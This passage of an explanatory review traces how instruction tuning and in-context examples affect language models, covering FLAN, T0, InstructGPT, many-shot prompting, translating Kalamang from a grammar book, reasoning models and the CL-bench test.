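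This is ironic, because Brown and colleagues had promoted prompts as an alternative to fine-tuning. But users kept the main convenience of prompting, because a single round of fine-tuning now served many tasks, including types that were not in the training data. The extra training was also short, with less than 2% as many steps as pre-training.

Practice at varied tasks explains only part of FLAN's gain, because the instructions also mattered. When Wei, Bosma and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same kinds of data without instructions, it averaged 37.3 over four held-out types of task, compared with 55.2 for FLAN. That version was at a disadvantage because it had to follow instructions in the test without any training on them. Another version, which received the name of the dataset before each input in both training and the test, averaged 47.0. FLAN's classification prompts also listed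 the permitted answers, which gave the model some of the information that examples had given GPT-3.

In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah discussed a smaller precursor to FLAN, a model with 770 million weights fine-tuned on 441 kinds of question. Performance collapsed when the researchers started from random weights instead of pre-trained ones. Shah took this as a sign that the pre-trained model already "knows" the relevant information and that fine-tuning gets it to use that knowledge. The result shows that pre-training was necessary, but fine-tuning could also have taught the model something new.

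Instruction training did not help FLAN on HellaSwag or Winogrande, where the task is already to continue a text and an instruction is largely redundant. It also made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at held-out tasks. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) found no such size limit. Its researchers trained T0, a model with 11 billion weights, on prompts from 36 contributors, and a version with 3 billion weights improved too. They suggested that their more varied prompts and different pre-training method might explain the different results.

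T0 matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth as many weights. The T0 researchers also tested GPT-3 on RTE, the two-label entailment test, using ten prompts with different wording. The wording from the GPT-3 paper scored 58.8%, and the other nine had a median of 53.0%, close to guessing. So GPT-3's published zero-shot score of 63.5% was nearer to its best case than to what a user could expect from an ordinary prompt.

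Benchmarks are a narrow sample of what people ask for. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI, only 3.5% of which were classification tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors, then used reinforcement learning to train it to produce answers that the contractors preferred. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Giving GPT-3 a few-shot prompt that helped it follow instructions lowered this figure to 71%, so the examples made up less than half of the difference.

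People preferred the answers of even a 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT model to those of the full GPT-3. But the same training lowered scores on some benchmarks, including DROP, HellaSwag and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these declines by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training.

### What examples add to an instruction

Wei, Bosma and colleagues also gave FLAN examples along with instructions, and average scores rose on every type of task. The gains were largest on tasks whose answers could take many forms, such as translation and factual questions. Examples also made scores depend less on the instruction's wording. On CB, the standard deviation across wordings fell from 14.7 points to 4.4.

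The effect of adding examples to the prompt varied across datasets as much as it had for GPT-3, even within one type of task. Among entailment tests, examples raised the score on CB by 18.5 points but lowered it on the third round of ANLI by 4 points. They made no difference on OpenBookQA.

GPT-3 accepted 2,048 tokens. By 2024, GPT-4o accepted 128,000 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted up to a million, so a prompt could hold an entire training set. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy on many datasets with a large number of possible labels kept rising as the prompt grew to thousands of examples.

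nostalgebraist's objection to 50 solved sums does not apply to a dataset such as BANKING77, which sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories, because a prompt needs at least 77 examples to show each category once. More examples then help to show where one category ends and the next begins.

Bertsch and colleagues found that the gains did not depend on the model processing many examples together, which suggests that it mainly finds and uses the relevant examples rather than building a general rule from the whole set. Their other comparisons fit this reading. Selecting the most relevant examples for each question worked very well in short prompts but helped less in longer ones, presumably because a long prompt already contained relevant examples. Shuffling the examples also mattered less in long prompts. Fine-tuning needed more data than prompting but could outperform it when given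 enough.

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores on 9 of 10 image datasets rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. On such a curve, going from 500 to 1,000 examples adds about as much as going from 5 to 10. GPT-4o also improved on most of the datasets, but less steadily.

Adding examples can stop helping before the context window is full. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) tested translation into languages with little training text, using models with windows of up to a million tokens. Most of the improvement came within the first 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples, and scores fell as the prompt approached the window's limit.

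### Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

Language models had seen practically no Kalamang, a newly documented language, so translating it is a much better test of learning than translating the languages GPT-3 translated. The test *Machine Translation from One Book* put a 500-page Kalamang grammar into the prompt, and the results suggested that a model could learn to translate the language from it.

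The book contains grammatical explanations and more than a thousand translated examples, and the original test did not separate their effects. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the explanations and the examples separately. They scored its translations of 100 test sentences with ChrF++, which measures the overlap of characters and words with a reference translation on a scale up to 100.

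| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Only the explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Only the translated examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Five examples chosen for each word of the sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the translated examples. Translations into English scored slightly higher with the examples alone than with the whole book. Translations into Kalamang scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book, but Aycock and colleagues showed that the scores closely followed the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt, and the whole book contained more of those words. Vocabulary probably also accounts for the gain from the book's explanations alone, since they quote some Kalamang words. A small translation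 model fine-tuned on the book's example sentences scored 34.2 into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the entire book.

Aycock and colleagues ran the same tests on Nepali, which was in Gemini's training data. Five examples for each word changed its score from 42.5 to 43.2 for translation into Nepali and from 65.2 to 64.9 for translation into English. Examples chosen the same way more than tripled the score for translation into Kalamang. So example translations help a modern model a great deal with a language it hasn't learned, but add almost nothing if it has. The improvement in Kalamang can't be due to task recognition alone, because the Kalamang words had to come from the prompt.

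Still, Gemini mostly drew vocabulary from the prompt. Translation was a familiar task, and there was little sign that the model used the book's grammar rules to translate. It could use some grammatical information in other tasks. When it had to pick the original Kalamang sentence over one with its words rearranged, adding a summary of the language's main features to the translated examples raised accuracy by up to 3 points.

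*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reran the Kalamang test on GPT-4.1, which scored 40.5 ChrF++ with the grammar alone and 55.1 when the prompt also included parallel sentences. The newer model did better with either prompt, but it still depended heavily on example sentences.

### Worked examples and reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training that began with thousands of samples of conversational reasoning and then relied heavily on reinforcement learning. A model trained this way already produces the intermediate steps that earlier prompts had to demonstrate, so one might expect examples to matter less.

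*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts with up to 128 examples, each containing a question, a worked solution and an answer. On mathematics, ordinary instruction-tuned models had erratic results, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, sometimes got worse as examples were added. Reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, improved. On geometry problems, Qwen3-14B scored 66.2% with 16 examples and 73.1% with 128. With its reasoning mode switched off, it scored 65.8% with the same 128 examples.

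Chung and colleagues argue that the reasoning models were learning procedures from the prompt, not just matching patterns. Their best evidence is that examples resembling the test question worked worse than dissimilar ones on the reasoning tasks but better on BANKING77. Two geometry problems can look alike and need different methods, so copying the method from the most similar example would often fail.

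Qwen3-14B's written working was also 24% shorter with 128 examples than with 16, which the researchers took as a sign that it had learned the methods. It may instead have imitated the length of the solutions in the prompt. The comparison starts at 16 examples, so it does not measure the gain over a prompt without examples. School geometry is also familiar material, so the examples could have led the model to use methods it had already learned.

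The order of the examples mattered more as their number grew, whereas Bertsch and colleagues had found the opposite on simpler tasks. With 64 examples on one mathematics task, Chung and colleagues raised the score by up to 5.4 points by ordering the examples so that each led smoothly into the next. The prompt therefore still affected the scores of reasoning models.

### Tests with new material

Researchers have since built tests around material that a model can't have learned in training. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 documents and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. One document sets out the laws and past cases of a fictional country, and the model has to decide new cases. Others describe an invented programming language or give experimental data that the model has to use to work out a scientific law.

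Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the documents, a model solved less than 1%, so nearly all the successes depended on information in the prompt. The hardest tasks required finding a pattern in data or working within a simulated environment, and models solved 11.8% of these. These results date from February 2026 and don't reliably indicate how the stronger models released since then perform.

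The models may have learned more than their low scores suggest. Experts graded each task on an average of 16.6 criteria. If a solution has to meet all of them, a model that meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, will solve only about 17% of the tasks. Dou and colleagues also traced many failures to models ignoring parts of the document, and some to trouble with long texts or with instructions. *CLBench-V* (2026), a related test that includes images, is designed to separate such causes, with one level for finding evidence in the material, another for applying new information and a third for learning new knowledge.

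*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve existing methods of organising the work on CL-bench and found limited gains over simply giving the model the whole document. It also traced the source of each requirement that a correct answer had to meet. The prompts stated 71.6% of these requirements explicitly and conveyed only 2.0% through examples. CL-bench therefore mainly tests learning from written rules and explanations, and a model could do well on it without being good at inferring a rule from demonstrations.

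*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that examples can help correct the expectations models acquired in training. The researchers tested models that read images as well as text, with 2 billion to 235 billion weights, and gave them between 0 and 32 examples. Unlike Brown and colleagues in some of their tests, they kept the instruction the same throughout, so that only the number of examples changed.
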